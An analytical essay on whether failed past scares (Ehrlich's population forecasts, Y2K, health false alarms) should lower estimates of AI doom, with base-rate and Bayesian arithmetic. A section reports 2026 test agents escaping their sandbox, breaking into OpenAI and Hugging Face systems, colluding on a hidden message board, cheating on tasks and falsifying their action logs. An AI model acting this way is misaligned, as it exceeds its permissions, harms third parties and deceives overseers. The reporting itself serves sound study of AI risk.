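Coercive population policies are the veterans' best evidence that a false alarm can ruin lives. In 1975 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, suspended civil liberties, and her government began a sterilisation drive. Officials with quotas to fill withheld salaries, licences and ration cards from people who refused, and in some places the police rounded men up. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in one year, 1976–77, and an official inquiry later recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the drive. Voters removed Gandhi from office in 1977, partly because of the drive, and the backlash also set back voluntary family planning.

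China's one-child limit lasted from about 1980 until 2015. In 1983, the worst year, doctors carried out about 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them under pressure or by force. Many parents wanted their one child to be a son, and some aborted or abandoned girls. The policy probably prevented far fewer births than its defenders claim, because China's birth rate had already more than halved during the 1970s, under an earlier campaign that was also often coercive.

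Ehrlich's book was only one of many influences on these policies. In the mid-1960s, before Ehrlich wrote it, US President Lyndon Johnson was delaying food shipments to India, partly to press the country to do more to limit population growth. In China, one of the most influential advocates of the one-child limit was Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across Western computer models of population in 1978. Those models were more closely related to the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* than to Ehrlich's work.

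Ehrlich wanted the United States to control its own population, preferably through a change in values but "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He also praised William and Paul Paddock's plan to stop sending food to countries that they thought nobody could save, including India. If the United States had followed the plan, it would have left Indians to go hungry just as the new wheat was making the country able to feed itself.

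The forecast therefore did harm partly because it was inaccurate and partly because people used it to excuse measures that would have been wrong even if it had been accurate. A government that fully believed *The Population Bomb* could have spent its money on schools for girls, clinics and better seed, which would have done a lot of good even though the famine never came. The lesson for anyone who expects a catastrophe is to prefer remedies they would not regret if they were wrong.

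### Ehrlich's own defence

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been fundamentally wrong. In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (Ehrlich and Ehrlich, 2009), he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the original book but was not named as its author, maintain that the book's basic message had become even more important. They admit underestimating how quickly the Green Revolution would spread, but they think the book's worst flaw was that it was too optimistic about the environment. They also say that its stories of famine and war were scenarios to help readers think about the future, not predictions.

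That is true of the stories, but the sentence about hundreds of millions of deaths appears outside them, in the prologue, as a plain statement about two particular decades.

Their argument about the environment is more serious. Modern farming uses a great deal of fossil fuel and in many places pumps water out of the ground faster than rain replaces it, so harvests that feed everyone today may be hard to sustain for a century. Farmers may or may not adapt again. But this claim differs from the one Ehrlich made in 1968, and it has no date. If he counts every future shortage as proof that he was right all along, he is doing what More complained the Club of Rome's modellers did.

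### The missing century

The Y2K problem began with an effort to save space. Programmers in the 1960s often stored data on punched cards that held only 80 characters, so they wrote 1965 as 65 and had their programs treat every year as part of the 1900s. Later databases often copied the layout of the cards, as engineers recall in an oral history by Columbia Engineering, so the habit survived after storage became cheaper. Most programmers didn't expect anyone to still be using their programs in 2000.

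A program that stores years as two digits calculates the age of a woman born in 1960 by subtracting 60 from the current year. In 1999 it correctly gets 39, but in 2000 it subtracts 60 from 00 and gets minus 60. Depending on how the programmer wrote it, it may then stop, drop the minus sign or pass the wrong number on to other programs. Date comparisons also go wrong, because 00 comes before 99. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, repeats a story from the late 1980s that the British retailer Marks and Spencer rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its computer read the expiry year as 1900, which made the meat appear nearly 90 years out of date.

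Martyn Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's Y2K work, so he knows the subject well but also has a reputation to defend. He describes several related faults. Some personal computers would set their clocks back to 1980 or 1994, and some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Programmers who thought every fourth year is a leap year got 2000 right by luck, but some who knew that century years are usually exceptions got it wrong because they forgot that every fourth century year is a leap year.

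Programmers had two main ways to repair dates. They could expand every year to four digits, which solved the problem permanently but meant changing the stored data and every connected system. Or they could use "windowing", in which a program might, for example, read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Windowing was quicker and cheaper, but it only postponed the fault until the window ran out. Neither method was difficult, but the work was expensive because a large company had millions of lines of code, often undocumented, and dates could be anywhere in them.

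### Engineers, forecasters and alarmists

Engineers had good reason to worry about Y2K, because some systems failed in tests with their clocks set forward. According to Thomas, when Chrysler ran such a test at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear operator found that its computers shut down the reactor, and the British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.

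Such faults were serious but uncommon. The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its machinery and found that about 10 percent of them used dates at all. Only about 4 percent of those, or roughly three of the 832, went wrong. Kraft still had to find those three, because it would have had to throw away any food that it couldn't be sure was properly cooked.

Engineers mostly warned that systems would fail unless someone fixed them. Forecasters who tried to predict how many would remain unfixed were less accurate. The US government's auditors, the GAO, said in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (March 1998) that it was clear that not all of the government's most important systems would be ready in time. The research firm Forrester predicted serious failures in vital systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. In *Year 2000 Recession?*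 (1998), the well-known Wall Street economist Yardeni told readers to "prepare for the worst".

The largest error concerned embedded chips, the tiny processors inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* counted about 35 billion of them in the United States and expected at least 1 percent, or 350 million, to fail. Tests in late 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001 percent, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). On the same count, that would be 350,000 chips, a much lower figure because few designers had made their machines depend on the year.

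The alarmists went much further, expecting the power grid, the banks and the food supply to collapse together, and some looked forward to it. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) gives the example of Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist who combined warnings about computers with an expectation of apocalypse. Many people with milder fears stored water and canned food.

Officials became more confident as the repairs went on. International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999) reports that John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, told Congress in November 1999 that the electricity, telephone and financial networks would make the change successfully, though some systems would remain unfixed. President Clinton also expected "no major national breakdowns", according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*. By December most officials in charge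 of the work expected only minor trouble, and they were right. The claim that experts predicted a catastrophe for 1 January 2000 therefore describes what some of them had feared a year or two earlier.

### What it cost and what broke

Nobody knows what the Y2K repairs cost. The US Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion for the United States, of which the federal government spent about $8.5 billion. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence for it is poor. The upper figure seems to come from a *Newsweek* journalist.

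Some of the money also bought things companies would have needed anyway. Firms replaced old computers a few years early, and many made their first complete list of the systems they owned. Within a week of the new year, Rankin (2000) argued in *Rankin On Thursday*, a New Zealand newspaper column, that these benefits exceeded the costs.

Y2K caused hundreds of failures. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, an oil pumping station failure that cut off supplies to Istanbul, and a $91,250 charge to a customer of a New York State video shop, as though a film were 100 years overdue. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process intelligence from some of its satellites for two and a half hours. Engineers fixed most of the failures within hours or days.

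One failure in Britain was much worse because nobody noticed it at first. Nine hospitals used a computer system called PathLAN to calculate pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The risk depends on the mother's age, which the system got wrong from January 2000. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The mistake was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusually high number of babies with the condition.

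### Rats in Hamelin

In January 2000, the economist W. Brian Arthur told a fable about Y2K in *The last word on Y2K* (Arthur, 2000). Just before the year 1000, a rumour spreads through Hamelin that the new era will bring rats. The town hires rat preventers at great expense, and no rats appear in the public buildings. The city fathers then summon the preventers and ask why they spent so much money on rats that did not exist.

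The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention can make a danger look as if it had never existed. The quiet of 1 January 2000 therefore does not prove that Y2K was a hoax. But someone who sold protection against a nonexistent danger could also credit the protection when nothing happened. The way to tell the difference is to look at what happened in places that did not prepare.

The Australian economist John Quiggin looked at places that had done little to prepare for Y2K. He had predicted in 1999 that very little would go wrong, so his own reputation is at stake. Quiggin points out that Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and that its head thought only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe and most poor countries did even less. One semi-official British group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks, and the American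 and Australian governments planned to evacuate embassy staff from some countries. None of these places suffered serious failures, and neither did the many small firms and schools in rich countries that had done nothing.

Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thinks people should have used "fix on failure" for all but a few vital systems, waiting for a program to go wrong and then repairing it, as they do with other bugs. Managers chose otherwise because recommending this would have saved the firm some money if all went well but exposed them to lawsuits if anything failed. Recommending checks on everything could never make them look foolish, because a quiet New Year would seem to prove that the checks had worked.

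### The replies to Quiggin

Defenders of the spending say that countries such as Italy depended less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for a rich country, and adds that places with old equipment should have suffered most. But Italy spent about $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999 alone, according to figures Thomas quotes. That is $97 per telephone line, a crude measure that adjusts for how much a country relied on digital systems, against $195 in the United States. Italy is therefore evidence that half the American effort might have been enough, but not that none was needed.

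Bulgaria is a better example for Quiggin's argument. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under the United Nations to coordinate repairs, gives $2 for Bulgaria and $318 for Sweden on the same kind of index. Bulgaria used far fewer computers for vital tasks, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

A second reply is that countries that started late benefited from the work of those who started earlier. In 1996 repairs cost $1 or $2 per line of code, and experts expected the price to pass $4 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents, because programmers had written tools that found and corrected dates automatically. The early starters had also learned which machines were safe, and had pushed manufacturers to correct products sold everywhere.

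Quiggin asks why Australia didn't then wait as well. It is a good question for Australia, but if every country had waited, nobody would have written the tools. Waiting was also a gamble, because nobody could have known in 1996 that the price would fall so far. Early spending that looks wasteful for one country may have been useful to the world.

Defenders also say that many organisations repaired their systems afterwards, or got through the night with extra staff and manual controls. Some set their clocks back. The Senate committee noted that companies have no reason to publicise a problem they have already fixed, and that 32 countries officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described some. The defenders may well be right, but they are largely conceding Quiggin's point, because a small shop that could mend its till on 3 January without anyone noticing didn't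 need to hire a consultant in 1998.

Waiting to fix systems until they fail works when a failure is obvious and someone can correct it before it does much damage, as when a ticket machine jams. In the Down's syndrome tests, the failure was a slightly wrong number on a hospital form, which was hard to spot. By the time anyone noticed the pattern, it was too late for some of the families.

Quiggin also argued from the lack of critical failures in 1999. The research firm Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would come that year, as programs began to handle later dates. Since none had been critical, he argued, the best estimate for 2000 was zero, even if people did no more repairs. But most large organisations had been repairing their systems for years by then, so their experience in 1999 doesn't show how an unrepaired system would have behaved. Some systems also failed that year.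 In December, card machines across Britain rejected customers' cards, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years later, Quiggin accepts that large organisations with critical systems needed to repair them and did it well. He objects to what everyone else was told to do. The government body on whose board he sat had no vital systems that relied on dates, yet its instructions included checking the microwave ovens. Thomas agrees that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and says that some firms refused to certify equipment that contained no clock.

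It is unclear how much of the Y2K spending went to necessary repairs rather than to items such as microwave ovens, because hardly anyone tried to find out. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars and published a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits. The repairs probably prevented a great deal of disruption in banks, hospitals, factories and government offices, while a substantial part of the spending elsewhere probably achieved little. The record contains no evidence that society would have collapsed without the repairs.

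Extropian veterans who list both the population forecasts and Y2K as failed scares are therefore right about Ehrlich's and Gary North's predictions, but wrong about the engineers' warnings.

| Case | Was the danger real? | Did people avert it? | What did the response cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass famine in the 1970s and 1980s | Hunger was real, but Ehrlich greatly overstated its scale and wrongly thought it too late to prevent | In part, mainly through new crops; birth rates fell too late to make much difference before 1990 | Millions of coerced sterilisations and abortions in India and China |
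| Y2K | Yes for systems that relied on dates, no for the collapse of society | Yes in most critical systems; elsewhere, repairs after a failure would often have been enough | Perhaps $300–500 billion worldwide, some of it on equipment that firms would soon have replaced anyway |

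## Which past cases belong in the comparison with AI

The claim that AI will probably cause human extinction is both a prophecy about the end of the world and a warning about a new technology, and some of the engineers building that technology take the warning seriously. Prophecies about the end of the world have all failed so far, but many warnings about new technologies have come true. How much the past counts against the claim therefore depends on which past cases one compares it with.

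### One warning, several base rates

A narrower reference class, like the neighbours who had used the homeowner's own builder, is not always available. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a sixty-year-old woman will live to eighty. His records show that 70 percent of women her age do, but only 50 percent of those who smoke and 85 percent of those who run several times a week. This woman smokes and runs, and he has few records of women who do both. If he also matches her job, home town and parents' ages at death, she is the only person left in the class, and he has no past cases to use.

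The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most theories of probability have their own version of the problem if they give any real guidance about what to believe. People often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. Hájek proposes making every probability conditional on a description. The woman has a 50 percent chance of reaching eighty given that she smokes, and an 85 percent chance given that she runs. These statements don't contradict each other, because there is no single probability of her reaching eighty apart from any description. But he concedes that the practical problem remains, because the insurer still has to set one price.

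The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. His advice doesn't help much with AI, because the class of warnings that a machine more intelligent than people would kill everyone has no settled cases, and anyone who wants a broader class has to decide which features of the warning to ignore.

Past warnings are a better guide to AI if they resemble it in ways that affect whether a warning comes true. Similarly, a life insurer should ask whether an applicant smokes, not how long her surname is, because smoking affects how long people live. Whoever collects the warnings should also choose them without looking at how they turned out.

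### A list made of failures

The veterans' list does not meet the second condition. Max More's 2023 and 2024 articles cite past predictions as examples of error, and neither follows a selection rule that would have required him to include warnings about asbestos or tobacco as well. The four forecasts that Reason collected have the same fault.

People who favour precaution have made the opposite mistake. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of case studies, and in each one people had ignored a warning that proved right. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in a later volume, explains that the editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Someone who read only the 2001 volume might conclude that warnings are nearly always right.

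### Mazur's 31 controversies

The sociologist Allan Mazur avoided this problem in his 2004 book *True Warnings and False Alarms* by using someone else's list. According to Resources' review of the same name, he took 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless. He then used research from the following decades to judge who had been right.

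Mazur found that 18 of the 31 warnings, or 58 percent, were about real threats to health. If the 31 were a random sample, the share of all such warnings that were about real threats could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. But they were not quite random, because Lawless picked warnings that had caused a public controversy, which left out those that everybody ignored and those that everybody accepted at once.

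Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning would prove true. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news wasn't already full of other health scares. Hype from journalists or campaigners made no difference to how likely a warning was to be true. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss warnings of AI doom just because the people making them give their books alarming titles.

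AI doom does rather badly on the other two signs. Research organisations have published a good deal of evidence that AI systems misbehave, but the claim about extinction reaches the public mainly through books, open letters and campaign groups. It is also spreading at a time when AI is in the news for many other reasons. But these signs are only rough. Rachel Carson was right that DDT harmed wildlife, even though she was a writer and not a research scientist, and *Silent Spring* came out soon after a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

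### The 88 alleged false alarms

In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched the literature, including books by critics of regulation, for cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and interviewed experts. They found 88 cases and checked each against later scientific reviews. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and scientists were later at least 67 percent confident that it did not exist.

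Only four cases met both conditions. Hansen and Tickner's chapter lists all 88, which divide as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| Still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Vaccines and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
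| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

One of the four was the swine flu scare of 1976. A new strain of flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919, and three popular theories about flu all suggested that a major epidemic was due. The American government set out to vaccinate everybody and reached 40 million people, but the epidemic never came and the vaccinations led to some deaths. The officials were wrong despite having expert advice and several plausible mechanisms. But Hansen and Tickner point out that the virus could have killed millions if it had returned, so the decision may have been reasonable at the time.

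Four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false. The definition excludes the scare about vaccines and autism, which was certainly false, because no government restricted the vaccine. But the eleven unregulated alarms can't all be added to the four, because they include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women. The 32 uncertain cases matter even more, because if all of them proved harmless, false alarms would outnumber real risks by 36 to 28.

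Cox's *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) objects that the study also calls many uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately high estimates of a danger as the true values. Cox has a point, because the 28 real risks include the flavouring MSG, which American food regulators regard as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner also leave the effects of electromagnetic fields undecided, whereas Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* finds no support in research for the claim that fields from power lines noticeably increase leukaemia.

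Hansen and Tickner's study shows that people who compile lists of false alarms often include real dangers. The critics' lists contained asbestos in schools, second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer, and damage to the ozone layer. Global warming and DDT are also among the 28 real risks, and both subjects appear in More's examples of mistaken alarm. Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, but their study can't show this because it did not count the ignored dangers.

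### Warnings that came true

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. In 1925 the American physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. Drivers in some countries were still using leaded petrol almost a century later.

CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, are the best example for people who want to judge a danger by its mechanism. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured such a loss. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production.

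None of these was a warning of extinction. Asbestos and lead harmed people for decades, and doctors could study the victims while everyone else carried on. Even with CFCs, scientists measured the damage in time for governments to act. Mazur's 58 percent is therefore some guide to whether a warning of serious harm from AI is true, but it can't be used as the probability that AI will kill everyone. A person could reasonably think that AI will probably do serious harm but probably won't cause extinction.

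### AI beside population, grey goo and Y2K

Five features matter especially when comparing AI with the earlier scares, because they affect how well people can foresee a disaster or whether they can stop it.

| | Population | Grey goo | Y2K | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the technology exist? | The danger came from population growth, which was real | No | Yes | Capable AI does, but superintelligence does not |
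| Do the experts building it give the warning? | Nobody was building anything, though some crop breeders shared the fear | Drexler described the machine, but nobody was building it | Yes, about faults; much less about social collapse | Many warn of losing control; fewer predict extinction |
| Can people correct errors afterwards? | Yes, but too late for those who starve | Probably not, if the machine worked as its critics feared | Usually within days | Yes so far; disputed for superintelligence |
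| Can the hazard act against its controllers? | No | Only by copying itself and spreading | No | Yes, in a limited way |
| Have people seen partial failures? | Yes, in real famines | No | Yes, in tests and in early errors | Yes |

Y2K is the past case most like AI. The engineers were right about the faults, but society did not collapse as some people expected. If AI follows the same pattern, its faults are real and worth spending a good deal of money to repair, but anyone who expects them to cause extinction needs further evidence.

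But unlike a Y2K date fault, which stayed where it was until a programmer found and repaired it, an AI system might act to avoid being corrected. This difference could matter more than all the similarities. Grey goo would have been harder to stop than Y2K, but even Drexler's replicators would not have planned how to defeat the people fighting them. In 2026, AI agents made plans of roughly this kind on a small scale.

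### The July intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to attack either company.

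OpenAI let the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone on their own task but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

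Many of these agents had a task that was impossible to complete honestly. They had found a way to cheat that produced the right answer, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they got it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but went ahead anyway.

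An earlier group of agents had built a message board on the same internal software, and OpenAI's security team erased it while repairing the system. Within days, agents in the next round of tests found a way to build another. Y2K programmers did not face this problem, because the programs they corrected did not look for new ways to get dates wrong. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it examined. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program, but human investigators have to rely on the same records.

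The incident is also fairly weak evidence against More's expectation that AIs would compete with each other. Hundreds of agents with different tasks cooperated, and some risked failing their own test to get information that would help the others. But the agents were all trying to defeat the same scoring program, and many were copies of the same model. Rival companies' AIs might have much less reason to help each other.

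This incident was very far from causing human extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, they often got in each other's way, and OpenAI eventually stopped the tests and locked away the model most responsible. To kill everyone, AI systems would have to keep running after people tried to shut them down, gain control of far more than a few companies' computers, and overcome determined resistance in the physical world.

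OpenAI was also testing the models with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe. That is reassuring if true, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI received the alert that exposed the intrusion.

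METR's account also has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so many records to read that they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though METR says the report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

Yudkowsky can fairly cite the incident as support for one step in his argument, that training can produce a system that works against its makers' restrictions in pursuit of a goal they did not intend. The veterans can reply that the system was weak enough for people to notice, investigate and repair the damage, and that they expect people to learn to make AI safe through failures like this. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and tightened its security. The veterans' reply depends on later failures being as easy to find, but an agent trying to deceive human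 investigators, instead of a scoring program, might leave much less evidence.

### Warnings from inside the companies

A week after OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance too fast for people to understand or control, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

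Despite that headline, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development in future, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the statement, makes the same distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The signatories know more about these systems than most outsiders, and they were asking for a way to restrain their own industry. That makes them more credible than Ehrlich, who studied butterflies and had no special knowledge of farming. Their warning is also harder to dismiss as ignorance of technology.

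But the signatories have an interest in the outcome. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company had helped to shape the petition's wording. A company that wants to slow down has good reason to want its rivals to slow down too. A petition also doesn't show how many of the signatories' colleagues disagree.

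The statement is still good evidence that many people inside the companies take the danger seriously. But like the one-sentence statement of May 2023, it does not show how many of them accept AI doom. Knowing how to build a system also doesn't make someone an expert on how the rest of society will respond. A Y2K engineer might have known which program would fail without knowing whether the shop that used it could manage with pencil and paper for a week.

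### Whether AI research is feeding itself

The signatories were especially worried that AI would soon take over AI research. If better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, people might have very little time to correct a mistake. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this process would accelerate without any more researchers or computer chips. In their basic model, it does so if

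a + (b × c) > 1

If AI algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, the pace of further improvements changes directly by *a* percent, and AI systems become *c* percent more capable. If AI systems become 1 percent more capable, the pace of improvements rises by *b* percent because the systems help with the research.

Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so the rate of growth would gradually fall unless companies added more researchers or chips. If AI systems became twice as useful in research, b would be 1.6 and the total would be 1.2. The rate of growth would then rise by itself, at least until something such as a shortage of data held it back.

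Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to real data using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since AI agents that write code arrived, the gain per point has been about 9 percent, well below the estimated threshold.

This fits More's expectation of a fast but limited surge better than it fits a sudden explosion of intelligence. But Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate a rough calculation and see ample evidence that the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also point out that AI could become much better at narrow research tasks without becoming equally good at everything else.

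AI can also become dangerous without speeding up its own development, because companies keep adding chips and researchers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without an intelligence explosion. But faster progress would leave less time between one failure and the release of a more capable system. Engineers had several years to find and repair the Y2K faults before 2000. If AI research passed the 15 percent threshold, the people trying to make AI safe might have much less time.

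## What a record of failed warnings can show about probability

The veterans think past scares should lower people's estimates of the probability of AI doom, while their critics think the reduction should be very small. Neither side usually calculates its size, but two rules of probability make a rough estimate possible. Nobody has measured the real inputs, so the ones below are illustrative. They still show how much a record of failed warnings can change someone's estimate and what else the answer depends on.

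### Counting failures

In the 18th century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if she knows only that it has always risen before. His answer is now called the rule of succession. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it will happen in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If no predicted disaster has happened, *s* is zero and the chance that the next one will is 1/(n + 2). After three failed scares, that chance is 1/5, or 20 percent. After thirty, it is 1/32, or about 3 percent. It falls to 1 percent after 98 failures and to 0.1 percent after 998.

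Laplace's rule of succession works as if the observer had seen one success and one failure before she started counting, which stops her from becoming certain too soon. Someone who has bought three second-hand cars without a breakdown has some evidence that such cars are reliable, but can't conclude that they never break down. For the same reason, it is a mistake to conclude that the risk of human extinction is zero because it hasn't happened yet.

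Laplace's rule assumes that the cases are independent. Ehrlich and the Club of Rome both underestimated how quickly people would adapt, so the second failure tells us less than a failure with a different cause would. It is also unclear how to count failures. Harold Camping gave three dates for Judgment Day, which could be three failures or one. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil correct a related fault, that the answer can depend on how one divides up time. For a shop that has gone two years without a burglary, the ordinary rule gives a 25 percent chance of one in the next year when counting in years, but about 33 percent when counting in days.

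The cases must also be similar. Suppose twenty lorries have crossed an old bridge safely, each a little heavier than the one before. An engineer who warned about several of them looks foolish by now, but the crossings are weak evidence that the bridge would hold a lorry twice as heavy as any of them. Likewise, the AI models that companies have released so far without killing everyone are weak evidence that much more powerful ones would be safe. The choice of cases matters at least as much as their number, since the rule gives about 58 percent for Mazur's list of health controversies.

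Finally, Laplace assumed a uniform prior, treating every possible rate of success as equally likely before seeing any cases. With no cases, his rule gives 50 percent. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that this prior typically makes the rule overestimate the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends starting from a lower figure based on common sense or other reference classes.

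The sceptics' best reply to the figure of 20 percent is a good one: hardly anybody would give a new technology an even chance of killing everyone before hearing anything about it. Suppose a sceptic starts at 1 percent, and holds that view about as firmly as if she had seen one disaster in a hundred cases. After *n* failed scares, her estimate is 1/(100 + n). Three failed scares lower it from 1 percent to 0.97 percent, and thirty lower it to 0.77 percent.

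Her estimate is low almost entirely because it was low before she considered the failed scares. It would still be low if she had never heard of Ehrlich. A short list of failed warnings can justify an estimate near zero only if the person's estimate was already near zero.

Some people doubt that anyone should estimate the probability of extinction by AI at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there is no reference class on which to base such an estimate. This argument counts against both Yudkowsky's confidence and anyone who calls the risk negligible because of past scares.

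Others accept that no single class is right and combine several. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, gives each class a weight and takes a geometric mean, which for two equally weighted figures is the square root of their product. One of the classes is species that died out because a more intelligent one appeared, as many large animals did soon after humans arrived. The choice of average greatly affects the result. For equally weighted rates of 20 percent and 0.2 percent, the geometric mean is 2 percent, while the ordinary average is about 10 percent. A single rate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next most extreme value.

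### What an alarm adds

Laplace's rule treats each warning as an independent trial with the same unknown chance of being right. Bayes' rule is more useful here because it separates how likely a danger was before the warning from how much the warning raises that probability.

Imagine a thousand new technologies, of which 50, or 5 percent, would cause a catastrophe. People raise the alarm about 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the harmless ones. That makes 45 true alarms and 285 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is true is

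45 / (45 + 285) ≈ 14 percent

Most alarms in this world are false, and an accurate account of the 285 false ones could fill a long book. Even so, an alarm nearly triples the probability of catastrophe, from 5 percent to 14 percent.

Now suppose people are so nervous that they also raise the alarm about 90 percent of the harmless technologies. There are then 45 true alarms and 855 false ones, so the chance that an alarm is true is 45/900, or 5 percent. That is the same as the probability before the alarm, so the alarm gives no information about the danger. The probability would fall below 5 percent only if people were more likely to raise the alarm about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones.

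The veterans' list gives a count of false alarms but not the share of harmless technologies that provoke them, because it leaves out all the harmless technologies that nobody expected to end the world, such as the washing machine and the ballpoint pen.

Odds make it easier to combine the alarm with other evidence. A 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. The alarm is three times as common for dangerous technologies as for harmless ones, so it changes the odds to 3 to 19. Suppose researchers also run a test, and its result is four times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is harmless. The odds become 12 to 19, or about 39 percent.

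If everyone then concludes from past scares that alarms are worthless, the factor of three disappears, leaving the factor of four and odds of 4 to 19, or about 17 percent. False alarms can make a warning useless as evidence without weakening the evidence from the test. But people may have raised the alarm because of the test, in which case counting both at full strength would use the same evidence twice. Yudkowsky's supporters should be careful not to do that when they cite both an experiment and the experts it alarmed.

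The veterans can contest the starting estimate of 5 percent. Killing every human being is much harder than killing a great many, and no technology has come close to doing it. If they start at 0.1 percent, the same alarm raises the probability to only about 0.3 percent, and the alarm and the test together to about 1.2 percent. To reach even odds, they would need evidence that is 999 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not.

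This is a more careful version of Max More's demand for strong evidence. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* opens with a similar demand from the astronomer Carl Sagan, that apocalyptic predictions meet "higher standards of evidence" than claims about matters where less is at stake. Sagan made such predictions himself, as one of the scientists who warned about nuclear winter. But his reason is odd, because high stakes usually justify acting on weaker evidence, as when an airline grounds a plane because of a strange noise. The better reason to ask for stronger evidence is that extinction is rare, so it starts with a lower probability.

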